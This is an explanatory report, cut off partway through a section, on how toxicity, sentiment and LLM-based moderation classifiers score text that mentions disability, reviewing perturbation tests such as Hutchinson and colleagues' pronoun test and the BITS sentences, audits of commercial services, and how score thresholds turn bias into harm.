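# How biased text classifiers can harm people with disabilities

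## What is a text classifier, and what counts as bias about disability?

A text classifier is a program that reads text and gives it a score or label. Platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, companies use them to measure how people feel about a brand, and employers use them to sort job applications. One of the best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered to websites and researchers since 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, based on how likely readers are to find it rude or abusive. It scored "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62 and "I am a tall person" at 0.03. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, all at Google, published these scores in *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019) and again in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020).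 NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

Neither sentence is rude. "I am a person" scored 0.08, so adding the mental illness raised the score by 0.54, while making the person tall lowered it by 0.05. "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a blind person" 0.39. Mentioning mental illness raised the score even in a promise of support, from 0.14 for "I will fight for people" to 0.54 for "I will fight for people with mental illnesses". Researchers call such a gap a score difference, which is the score of a sentence with a disability mention (a word or phrase that refers to a disability or a disabled person) minus the score of a comparison sentence. These few sentences only illustrate a larger experiment.

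About 1.3 billion people have a disability, according to the United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025). Hutchinson and colleagues assume that disabled people are more likely than others to talk about disability. If so, a classifier that penalizes words about disability mostly penalizes disabled people, even though it has no information about who is writing.

### How a classifier learns, and what its score means

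Perspective learned to associate mental illness with rudeness from examples, not from a rule that someone programmed. Developers of a classifier collect many texts and ask people to label each one, for instance as toxic or not toxic. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores come close to the labels, and the finished model can score texts that nobody has labelled. In the simplest design, every word has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the words in a comment and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A word that appears more often in comments labelled toxic gets a positive weight, even if the annotators were objecting to something else in those comments. Larger models weigh words in combination, but they can also learn to treat a word as a sign of toxicity because of the comments it appears in.

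Jigsaw released a large set of online comments for a public competition. Annotators had marked 4,889 of them as mentioning psychiatric or mental illness, and had labelled 21% of these as toxic, compared with about 8% of the whole set. Hutchinson and colleagues found that words about guns, homelessness and drugs were unusually common in the comments about mental illness. They offer this as a likely explanation of the bias. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers can measure Perspective's biases but cannot trace their sources, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about its data and its annotators.

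The score is also easy to misinterpret. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions were looser, and that meeting either condition could be enough for the label. Jigsaw then scaled the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike that of any real forum. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62 readers in 100 would object to the sentence, and it doesn't measure how offensive the sentence is. Comparing two sentences scored by the same version of the model is more reliable than interpreting either score alone.

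Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without numbering the versions, so the scores from 2019 and 2020 describe the model only as it was then. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, will close after December 31, 2026, partly because demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the test. Developers can now also give the task to a large language model (LLM), a general model that generates text and can also classify, moderate or rank it on request.

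What counts as a classifier's mistake depends on its purpose. Toxicity models help police conversation. Jigsaw lists tools that assist human moderators, give writers feedback as they type, and let readers choose how much toxicity they see. Sentiment models score how negative or positive a text is, often from -1 to +1, and organisations use them to follow public attitudes to a product or a topic. Hiring models match applicants to jobs. A toxicity score should therefore depend on how a writer treats other people, a sentiment score on the feeling the writer expresses, and a hiring score on whether the applicant can do the work.

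### When a disability mention should change the score

A toxicity classifier should take some account of disability, because a slur against disabled people is rude and should raise the score. Hutchinson and colleagues tested 56 English phrases for people with and without disabilities. Following guidelines from three American organisations, they sorted the phrases into recommended ones, such as "a person with depression", and non-recommended ones, such as "an insane person". In the 2019 version of the work, they treat a link between toxicity and the non-recommended phrases as desirable behaviour in the model. The problem is that many of the recommended phrases also raised the score.

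A classifier is biased about disability when the mention of a disability changes its score in a way that the classifier's purpose doesn't justify. A toxicity model should not raise its score for "I am a person with mental illness", because the sentence is a self-description. A sentiment model should score "My blind neighbour enjoyed the concert" as positively as the same sentence without the word "blind". But it may properly score "I have been in pain every day since the accident" as negative, since the writer is reporting something bad. In hiring, disclosure (a person's decision to tell others about a disability) can be a good reason to arrange an interpreter or a longer test, but it is not in itself a reason to rank the applicant lower.

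Some cases can't be sorted this way from the words alone. Some disabled people call themselves by old insults such as "crip", but the same word from a stranger may be abuse. Perspective scores a short text without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in what conversation, so it gives both uses the same score. Hartmann and colleagues list reclaimed slurs among the things it over-moderates. Better training on isolated sentences would not fix this, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two uses apart.

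Other remarks are hurtful without containing a rude word. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) includes a survey based on social media comments, one of which is "Life is not worth living if you can't walk." The survey asks people to rate separately how toxic and how ableist the comment is, on scales from 1 to 10. The reference to disability is what makes the comment hurtful, so a classifier trained to ignore such references would fail to flag it.

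A classifier can mark harmless text as harmful (over-flagging) or fail to mark harmful text (missed abuse), and the same classifier can do both. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), summing up earlier research, reports that classifiers are poor at recognising ableist language and that toxicity and sentiment models are heavily biased against disabled people. The literature review in *DisaBench* (2026) likewise cites both the raised scores and a 2024 finding that models rate harm lower than disabled people do.

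### Disability, ableism and the choice of words

Whether a low score for disability counts as an error depends partly on how one defines disability. In the medical model, disability is a condition of a person's body or mind for doctors to treat or cure. The social model distinguishes the condition, called an impairment, from the disability, which comes from how other people have arranged the world. A wheelchair user has an impairment everywhere but is disabled by a building with stairs and no lift. The preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, the main treaty on the subject, states that disability "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers".

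The social model counts attitudes among the barriers that disabled people face. On this view, if a sentiment classifier gives "a deaf person" a negative score, the score reflects how the people who wrote and labelled the training texts felt about deafness, and those feelings are part of the barrier. Someone who thinks of deafness purely as a misfortune may see nothing wrong with the score. Hutchinson and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2019, using "disability" for the condition and "handicap" for the barrier. They wrote that technology can remove such barriers but can also worsen them or create new ones. Work on accessible technology had mostly dealt with whether disabled people could use a device. They also wanted to ask how the software represents disabled people.

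Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. It includes pity and low expectations, so it can be friendly in tone. For example, a stranger who tells a blind woman how brave she is to do her own shopping may mean it as praise. Ableism is therefore distinct from toxicity. The survey in *Disability Across Cultures* uses "toxicity" to mean the hostile or negative environment that a comment creates, and "ableism" to mean the discriminatory attitudes, misconceptions and stereotypes that it carries. A model trained to detect rudeness won't necessarily detect condescension.

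Disabled people also differ over what to call themselves. Person-first language names the person before the condition, as in "a person with a disability" or "a person with dyslexia". Its supporters want to stress that a diagnosis doesn't define a person. Identity-first language, as in "disabled person" or "autistic person", treats the disability as part of who someone is. Many Deaf and autistic people prefer identity-first terms. Person-first terms have strong support among people with intellectual disabilities, and the UN treaty uses them throughout. Preferences vary within each community, and between countries and languages.

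Hutchinson and colleagues tested recommended phrases of both forms, such as "a blind person" and "a person with dyslexia". They call their division into recommended and non-recommended phrases the coarsest possible view, and note that it reflects English and American norms. People building a classifier therefore have no single approved wording to follow. If a model scores one form worse than the other, it penalises the people who have chosen that form.

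### The harms that might follow

Researchers on fairness in machine learning commonly divide harms into two kinds, following Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach (2017). Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example through a demeaning stereotype. A website does this kind of harm if it warns a man that his description of himself may offend others. Allocative harm comes from withholding a good or an opportunity, such as a job interview. A hiring model does this if it ranks an applicant lower because her CV mentions a disability award. Hiding someone's post can do both kinds of harm, since the writer loses a chance to speak and learns that the site treats his words as abuse.

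Hutchinson and colleagues give the best-known statement of what might go wrong for disabled people in the introduction to their 2020 paper. They write that models that respond inappropriately to mentions of disability could affect people who write, read or look for information about disability. Depending on how organisations deploy them, these models could reduce people's autonomy and freedom of speech, perpetuate stereotypes or inequities, and harm people's dignity.

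Every part of that claim is conditional. The team measured scores but did not follow any disabled writer, count deleted posts or examine a working platform, and it called its three scenarios of the consequences hypothetical. For the score of 0.62 to reduce somebody's freedom of speech, a site would have to use the classifier on real posts, the raised score would have to trigger some action, such as hiding the post, and nobody could have noticed and reversed the error in time. For the score to create or reinforce a stereotype, other people's beliefs would also have to change or harden. Much of the argument therefore depends on the deployment context, which includes where a classifier is used, what its score triggers, and who can check or reverse the result.

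In 2019, Hutchinson and colleagues wrote that they considered these barriers real, and argued that censoring a person's self-description may harm their autonomy and self-respect. Their argument about the effects of censorship is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often classifiers cause such censorship.

### The same interests in the UN Convention

International law already covered the interests in that list. The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006 (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary*, 2026). More than 190 states have ratified it and are legally bound by it. The Convention does not specifically mention AI, but Quinn, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the subject, uses the rights in it as the basic standards for judging the technology in his report *Rights of persons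 with disabilities* (2021).

Article 3 lists general principles, beginning with dignity and autonomy and including non-discrimination and equality of opportunity. Article 8 commits states to "combat stereotypes, prejudices and harmful practices" concerning disabled people in all areas of life. According to UN Geneva (2020), Quinn's predecessor, Catalina Devandas Aguilar, told the Human Rights Council that the article was there to fight "ableist" prejudices. In the text submitted to the UN General Assembly for adoption, Article 27 requires states to prohibit disability discrimination in all forms of employment, including "conditions of recruitment, hiring and employment". It also allows affirmative action and requires reasonable accommodation at work, so a system that takes note of a disability in order to help is compatible with it.

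Free expression fits least well. Article 21 opens by requiring states to ensure that disabled people can seek, receive and impart information and ideas on an equal basis with others. An argument that a moderation system violates the article by over-flagging has to rest on this general wording. In a commentary on the article, Cera (2017) shows that it mostly turns the usual freedom from interference into a duty to provide public information in accessible formats and to recognize sign languages and Braille. Its provisions on private companies on the internet also concern accessible formats.

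The United Nations Convention's definition of discrimination is more useful here because it covers unintended harm. Under Article 2, a distinction or restriction on the basis of disability counts if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing the equal enjoyment of rights. The score of 0.62 could therefore count even if nobody at Jigsaw intended it. Article 4 extends states' duty to discrimination by private enterprises, and the United Nations' 2025 note interprets this as a responsibility to regulate the AI industry. An effect still has to be shown, and the same note reports a lack of statistics and few evidence-based studies on how AI treats disabled people.

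## Do classifiers score text differently when it mentions disability?

Older classifiers scored text differently when it mentioned disability, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the classifier, the sentence and the words used for the disability. The average score barely changed in some tests, while in others a single term changed a neutral sentence's score from good to nearly the worst possible. There is much less evidence on disability for the systems that platforms use today.

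The most direct evidence comes from perturbation tests, which change only the reference to a person in a sentence and record how the classifier's score changes. Any difference in score must therefore come from the new reference. The tests also don't require anyone to decide which texts are really toxic, a common difficulty in counting a classifier's errors.

### The pronoun test

Hutchinson and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on disability. They used 56 phrases for people with disabilities, 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended, and sorted them into twelve types of disability, such as hearing, mobility and mental health. As controls, they added two phrases for people without disabilities, "a person without a disability" and "a normal person".

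They then randomly selected 1,000 sentences containing "he" or "she" from a collection of Reddit comments and replaced the pronoun with each phrase in turn. For instance, "I think he lives near the station" would become "I think a blind person lives near the station". Perspective scored both versions, and the team subtracted the original's score from the altered version's.

On average, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 and the non-recommended ones raised it by 0.057. The team repeated the test with Google's sentiment model, which scores text from -1 to +1. The recommended phrases lowered the sentiment score by 0.04 on average, and the non-recommended ones lowered it by 0.06. The table gives the average score differences for each type of disability, rounded to two decimals. A positive toxicity figure and a negative sentiment figure both mean a worse score.

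| Phrases about | Toxicity, recommended | Toxicity, non-recommended | Sentiment, recommended | Sentiment, non-recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 | -0.02 | -0.03 |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 | -0.02 | -0.09 |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 | -0.09 | -0.27 |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 | -0.03 | -0.15 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 | -0.14 | -0.01 |
| Short stature | 0.02 | 0.06 | -0.01 | -0.03 |
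| Cognitive disability | 0.00 | 0.12 | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| Physical disability | 0.00 | 0.02 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Disability in general | 0.00 | 0.04 | -0.05 | -0.10 |
| Epilepsy | -0.01 | 0.02 | -0.03 | -0.03 |
| Mobility | -0.01 | 0.03 | -0.11 | -0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | -0.02 | 0.08 | -0.06 | -0.02 |
| No disability (control) | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.05 | -0.02 |

The 2020 paper states that all categories of disability are associated with toxicity to varying degrees, but this is true only of the non-recommended phrases. Among the recommended phrases, six of the twelve types raised the toxicity score, three left it about the same, and three lowered it slightly. "A blind person", the only recommended phrase about sight, raised the score slightly more than the two phrases about sight that the guidelines advise against.

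The two models also differed in which disabilities led to worse scores. Recommended phrases about mobility, such as "a wheelchair user", made text score slightly less toxic but lowered its sentiment score by 0.11. The largest drop in the table, 0.27, comes from the phrase "an invalid", possibly because "invalid" also means "not valid".

Perspective's toxicity scores rose about eight times as much for the non-recommended phrases as for the recommended ones, and Hutchinson and colleagues consider part of that larger rise desirable. But their non-recommended list includes "a disabled person", which many disabled people call themselves, alongside old insults such as "a cripple". Any rise for "a disabled person" adds to the 0.057 figure for non-recommended phrases, even though there is no good reason for a toxicity model to penalise it.

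### Why the examples look so much worse than the averages

Adding "with mental illness" to "I am a person" raised the toxicity score by 0.54, but recommended phrases about mental health raised it by only 0.02 on average. The same team measured both effects with the same classifier. The team chose the short sentences as illustrations but drew the Reddit sentences used for the average at random. The short sentence contains almost nothing except the disability mention, so the mention largely determines its score. In a longer comment, the other words affect the score more. The average also covers four phrases, including "a person with depression", which may have had less effect than the words "mental illness".

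How much a mention of disability changes a score also depends on the score the sentence would otherwise get. When a simple classifier converts its total of word weights to a score, the conversion shrinks differences near both ends of the scale. Suppose a mention of mental illness always adds enough to the total to move a sentence from 0.08 to 0.62. The same addition would move a sentence from 0.95 to only 0.997, and from 0.001 to only about 0.02. Perspective is more complicated than this, but *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found a similar pattern for other groups. Changing the identity word generally moved the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. The researchers attribute this to the upper limit of the scale.

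An average also doesn't show how the changes are distributed. A mean rise of 0.007 could come from every sentence's score rising by 0.007, which would hardly ever change a moderator's decision. It could also come from one sentence in a hundred rising by 0.7 and the rest not changing, in which case a busy forum would flag harmless posts every day. Hutchinson and colleagues published averages by type and by phrase, but not the share of sentences that crossed a given score, so their results show that the bias existed but not how often it would have led to a wrong decision.

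### Is a pronoun a fair comparison?

Replacing "she" with "a person with quadriplegia" introduces a disability, but it also makes the sentence longer, turns a particular woman into an unidentified person, and can make the sentence sound odd. Any of these other changes might affect a classifier's score.

The appendix to the 2019 version gives results for two control phrases, "a person without a disability" and "a normal person". Both are longer than a pronoun and just as awkward in its place as the disability phrases, but each changed the toxicity score by less than 0.01. Length and awkwardness alone therefore don't explain the toxicity results.

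The evidence of bias is weaker for sentiment. "A person without a disability" lowered the sentiment score by 0.05, slightly more than the recommended disability phrases did on average. With that phrase as the baseline instead of the pronoun, the average effect of the recommended phrases disappears, though phrases about Down's syndrome, mobility and chronic illness still scored clearly lower. But this control phrase contains the word "disability", which may itself have lowered the score. "A normal person" doesn't contain the word and lowered the score by only 0.02. Each control is a single phrase, so neither gives a firm baseline. The safest conclusion is that Google's sentiment model gave lower scores to text mentioning some disabilities, not disability in general.

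### The BITS tests

A better baseline would be the same sentence with no description of the person, or with an ordinary adjective. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University used both in a set of test sentences called the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS). *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) introduced BITS, and *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) revised it. BITS has 1,126 sentences according to the 2021 paper's abstract, but that paper's disability test uses 1,560. The 2023 version has 1,920, including 420 that mention no group.

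BITS consists of ten templates with a gap for a description of a person. Five are neutral, such as "I am a ___ student" and "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden". The other five also contain a word for an emotion or an event, such as "gloomy" or "wonderful". The researchers filled the gap with terms from four lists:

- clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "autism spectrum disorder"
- terms common on social media, such as "deaf", "blind", "autistic" and "mentally handicapped"
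- terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical"
- ordinary adjectives, which in the 2023 version were "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high".

They edited the sentences to keep them grammatical, so a clinical term might yield "the neighbour with visual impairment". They then ran the sentences through four sentiment tools and two toxicity models. Their main measure is the average difference in score between sentences with a term and sentences without one. The table shows the 2023 results.

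| Classifier | Clinical terms | Social media terms | Non-disabled terms | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (sentiment) | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Google Cloud (sentiment) | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| TextBlob (sentiment) | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| DistilBERT (sentiment) | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.05 |
| Toxic-BERT, original (toxicity) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
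| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" (toxicity) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six classifiers have a statistically significant bias against disabled people. But significance only means that chance is unlikely to explain a difference, and the sizes of the differences vary a great deal. VADER's score falls by 0.25 for clinical terms, which is an eighth of its whole scale. Google's score falls by 0.04 for the same terms, less than it falls for ordinary adjectives, even though that list includes "good" and "great". BITS is therefore weak evidence that Google's model has a bias about disability, much like the pronoun test.

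How the tools work helps explain the large effects. VADER looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative scores and applies a few rules. In the 2021 test, sentences with a clinical term averaged exactly -0.31 in four of the five neutral templates, whether they were about a student, a child or a butterfly garden. "Depression" and "attention deficit disorder" got the lowest scores of the clinical terms. A dictionary that treats words like "depression" and "deficit" as negative would produce this pattern, since it gives a word the same value whether it names a condition or expresses a complaint.

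Venkit and Wilson found that TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a blind person" at -0.50 and the same sentence with "tall" at 0.00. It also treated "autistic" as negative but not "autism", so someone who writes "I am autistic" would get a lower score than someone who writes "I have autism".

DistilBERT, a small neural network, takes the context of a word into account, but it still scored sentences very differently when they contained clinical terms. In 2021 it gave "I am a ___ student" an average of about 0.61 with ordinary adjectives and -0.995 with clinical terms, a gap that spans most of the scale. The average gap across all the BITS sentences is far smaller, partly because most of them contain an emotion or event word that already pushes the score one way. As in the pronoun test, the effect was largest in sentences with little other content.

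Clinical terms hardly changed the two toxicity models' scores. The social media terms raised them, which Venkit and Wilson attribute mainly to "autistic" and "mentally handicapped". "Mentally handicapped" is outdated and some readers find it offensive, so a small rise might be justified, but "autistic" is a standard description. The second model had the larger average rise, even though its developers had trained it on data from a Jigsaw competition about reducing bias towards identity groups.

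The researchers also tested sentences that people had posted online. In the 2021 version, they took 211 sentences about disability from Reddit and Twitter and made about 4,200 by swapping in the terms from their lists. The 2023 paper reports that the original Toxic-BERT model gave an average toxicity score of 0.48 with social media terms and 0.08 with terms for non-disabled people. The 2021 paper gives lower scores for the same model and social media terms, 0.30 on Twitter and 0.22 on Reddit, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large in every version.

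The two sets of tests show that widely used classifiers gave text worse scores for mentioning some disabilities, and that the choice of words could affect the score more than the disability itself. The tests can't show whether a platform's moderation system does the same in 2026, because the six classifiers date from between 2014 and 2020 and Google has since replaced or updated much of its text analysis.

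### What audits of commercial services found

*Lost in Moderation* tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw in 2024 with more than five million queries. It used texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless, and looked separately at eight groups, including disabled people. One measure is roughly the chance that a hateful text gets a higher score than a harmless one, in a mix where half the texts concern the group in question. Guessing would give 50%.

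For disability, Amazon's service reached 96% on a collection of online comments and Perspective reached 95%. OpenAI's reached 83% on the comments and 93% on ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about minority groups. The latter was its best ToxiGen result for any of the eight groups. Google's service got only 45% on the comments and 41% on ToxiGen, which means it tended to give harmless texts higher scores than hateful ones. On ToxiGen, it did worst on texts about Jewish and disabled people, wrongly flagging as many as 99% of the harmless ones.

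*Lost in Moderation* lists disability among the groups that receive significantly less accurate moderation. Its figures suggest that this depends mostly on the moderation service. Google's had a serious problem with texts about disability, and Amazon's had a much smaller one. Error rates also depend on which texts a collection contains, and the texts about one group may be harder to judge than those about another.

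A perturbation test would avoid that problem, and the researchers ran one with 34 pairs of words, such as a term for a minority and a term for the majority. They drew no firm conclusion about disability because their main set of templates contained no disability terms and their collection of real posts had too few. They also hid parts of misclassified texts and recorded how the score changed. On ToxiGen, "disabled" was among the words that contributed most to false alarms. This suggests that the mention itself causes some errors, but it doesn't give an average effect.

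In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four services, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google and Clarifai. For each service, they calculated the difference between the shares of comments flagged in two groups. For OpenAI's service, the gap was 0.033 for disability, compared with 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender and 0.051 for ethnicity. The smaller gap for disability does not by itself show that the service treats disabled people almost fairly.

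But Achara and Chhabra compared comments about physical disability with comments about all other kinds of disability, such as mental illness and learning disabilities. A service that flagged every mention of disability would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, so the score doesn't show whether mentioning a disability makes a comment more likely to be flagged.

One side of the comparison probably also contains very few comments. Achara and Chhabra don't report the group sizes, but they took their comments from the collection Jigsaw released for its competition. Hutchinson and colleagues found thousands of comments about mental illness in that collection, but fewer than 100 about each other type of disability. If a service flags 30% of comments, chance alone will typically shift the rate in a sample of 100 by about five percentage points, which is more than the reported gap of 3.3. The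 measure also doesn't account for whether the comments deserved to be flagged. If people really are ruder when they write about mental illness than about wheelchairs, a good classifier should flag the two groups at different rates.

Achara and Chhabra's other experiment, which better shows how stable these services are, used an LLM to rewrite each comment with roughly the same meaning. For the disability comments, the share flagged by OpenAI's service changed by 21 percentage points, and the shares flagged by the other three services changed by 9 to 11 points. Part of the change was legitimate, because the rewriting sometimes replaced rude words with milder ones. Even so, the wording of a comment affected the outcome far more than the type of disability did.

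Newer moderation services may also react to disability in ways that toxicity scores don't capture. Many return separate scores for hate, violence, self-harm and other categories. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested one traditional service and four aimed at generative AI. It found that the services wrongly flagged speech related to identity groups more often than other speech, and that the reasons followed stereotypes. The services were more likely to flag content about disability for self-harm or health-related reasons, and non-Christian content for violence or hate. A post about living with depression could therefore get a low toxicity score and still trigger a filter. Anyone repeating the pronoun test today would need to record the scores for every category.

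### Large language models as moderators

Platforms can now also describe their rules to an LLM and ask it to decide whether a text breaks them. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on about 1,400 items from seven existing collections, half harmful and half benign. Each model had to either flag an item or leave it alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

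These averages cover everything from insults to requests for dangerous advice. The most relevant part is a sample of 200 statements about groups from ToxiGen, half of which human raters had judged toxic and half benign. Llama flagged 94% of the benign statements, Mistral-7B 61%, Gemma-2-9B 33%, Qwen2.5-7B 12% and OLMo 1%. But OLMo also missed 72% of the toxic statements, including one that said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma and Mistral both flagged that statement.

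Hu doesn't break the results down by group. *Lost in Moderation* drew texts about eight groups from ToxiGen, so perhaps a dozen of 100 benign statements would concern disability, too few for a reliable rate. A classifier can also have a high rate of false alarms without being biased about disability. In one collection, Llama flagged 97% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it would probably have flagged a sentence about a blind neighbour with or without the word "blind". Only comparing the two sentences could show whether the word made a difference.

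The answers also depended on how Hu set up the question. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Llama's false alarms on those harmless questions from 97% to 33%. Hu tested four models on three collections, and in 4 of the 12 combinations the swap reversed the main type of error, from flagging too much to missing harm or the other way around. A test of how an LLM treats text about disability would therefore have to use the platform's exact instructions, and a small edit to them might change the result.

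Most of Hu's models were small and already old by 2026. The newest, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, flagged about 10% of benign items and missed 19% of harmful ones. This suggests that newer models avoid the worst extremes, but it is little evidence of how they treat mentions of disability. Settling that question would take a large perturbation test comparing sentences with and without a disability mention on a moderation system in current use, and none of these audits of commercial services and LLMs includes one.

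### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Until it closes, researchers who still have access can check whether "I am a person with mental illness" still scores 0.62, but nobody can rerun the version that produced that score.

That version may have behaved quite differently from the current one, and Jigsaw published no list of what it changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used a later version to rescore a large set of text fragments that researchers use to test LLMs. About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. This change is far larger than the average effects in the pronoun test. If a new test of Perspective found that mentioning "a deaf person" did not raise the toxicity score, the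 bias might have gone, or the whole scoring scale might have shifted.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections to preserve what they can. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to run a new perturbation test, which requires scores for sentences that nobody has submitted.

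No single service is replacing Perspective. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a free software library that contains the two Toxic-BERT models from the BITS tests. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and they warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. A small forum that switches from Perspective to Detoxify may therefore get a classifier that gave higher scores for "autistic" in Venkit and Wilson's tests. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 categories, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, so findings about the service could become as hard to repeat as those about Perspective.

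Platforms can also download LLMs built for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and supply their own rules in the instructions. In Hu's comparison, these two flagged fewer than 5% of benign items but missed 35% and 50% of the harmful ones. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of such a model, so others could repeat a disability test on it for years if the researchers published the instructions they gave it.

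## When does a shifted score harm someone?

A raised toxicity score doesn't affect anyone until a system acts on it. The people who run the system decide what a score triggers and, in most moderation tools, at which threshold. Hutchinson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the same difference in score may matter more if it moves a comment from "not flagged" to "flagged" than if the comment stays on the same side of the threshold.

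The harm from over-flagging therefore depends on how many extra comments reach the threshold because they mention a disability. The flag-rate gap measures this. At a threshold t, it is:

flag-rate gap = P(score with mention ≥ t) − P(score without mention ≥ t)

P stands for the share of comments. If 5% of comments reach the threshold with the disability mention and 2% reach it without the mention, the gap is 3 percentage points. To measure over-flagging, researchers should count only harmless comments, because a classifier is supposed to flag abusive ones.

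### The same scores at different thresholds

Six of Hutchinson and colleagues' example sentences mention a disability. The two about mental illness scored 0.62 and 0.54, the two about deaf people 0.44 and 0.42, and the two about blind people 0.39 and 0.29. None of the three comparison sentences scored above 0.14.

At a threshold of 0.7, a site would flag none of these sentences, so the gap is zero. At 0.5 it would flag the two about mental illness, a gap of 33 percentage points. At 0.4 it would also flag the two about deaf people, and the gap would be 67 points. At 0.25 it would flag all six and still none of the comparison sentences. With the same classifier, then, changing the threshold can move the gap from zero to 100 points, and it also changes which disabilities get people flagged. Six sentences are too few to estimate the gap on a real site.

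Some real thresholds were fairly high. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an early documentation page for comment software used by news sites, gives a default of 0.8. A plugin for the forum software Discourse suggests 0.7 as a reasonable lower setting for a Perspective score that responds only to extreme toxicity. At Coral's default, all six sentences would have appeared. Mentioning a disability is more likely to matter when the other words in a comment already bring its score close to the threshold, as in an angry but acceptable complaint about a station lift that has been broken for months.

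The average score difference is a poor guide to the flag-rate gap at any one threshold. A comment that scores 0.62 reaches every threshold up to 0.62, which is 62% of the scale. The average score of a set of comments therefore equals its flag rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the average score difference equals the flag-rate gap averaged in the same way. The average rise of 0.007 for recommended phrases in the pronoun test means an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. If the gap were 7 points across one tenth of the scale and zero across the rest, a site with its threshold in that tenth would flag seven more comments in every hundred, and a site with any other threshold would flag no more. The gap can also be negative at some thresholds and positive at others, so an average of zero wouldn't rule out harm.

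### Five uses of a score

Hutchinson and colleagues described three hypothetical uses of a toxicity score: removing posts automatically, ordering posts for human moderators, and asking writers to reconsider their wording. Organisations also use text classifiers to monitor public sentiment and to rank people. The table compares what a biased score could do in each case.

| Use | Who it affects | Can they notice? | Can anyone reverse it? |
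|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | The writer, and readers who never see the post | The writer can if the platform sends a notice, but readers can't | Yes, on appeal, though often after the conversation has ended |
| Ordering posts for review | Writers whose posts wait longer or get more scrutiny | Rarely, because they can't see the queue | A moderator can approve the post but can't make up for the delay |
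| Prompts to reword | The writer | Yes, but they may not know which words caused the prompt | Only the writer, by keeping or restoring the original wording |
| Sentiment monitoring | Disabled people as a group, including those who wrote nothing | Almost never | An analyst can correct the figures, but earlier decisions may stand |
| Ranking people | The person ranked, such as a job applicant | Rarely, since they don't see the other applicants' scores | Only if someone rechecks the ranking before filling the places |

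**Automatic removal** is the most direct way a biased score can lead to a lost post. Hutchinson and colleagues thought it most worrying where no human checks the decision. They also pointed out that people reading or searching a forum would see fewer mentions of disability, which could make the public less aware of how common it is.

Large platforms make many decisions without a human, although outsiders can't always tell which ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million of these statements, submitted by eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as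 not automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, but their own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation.

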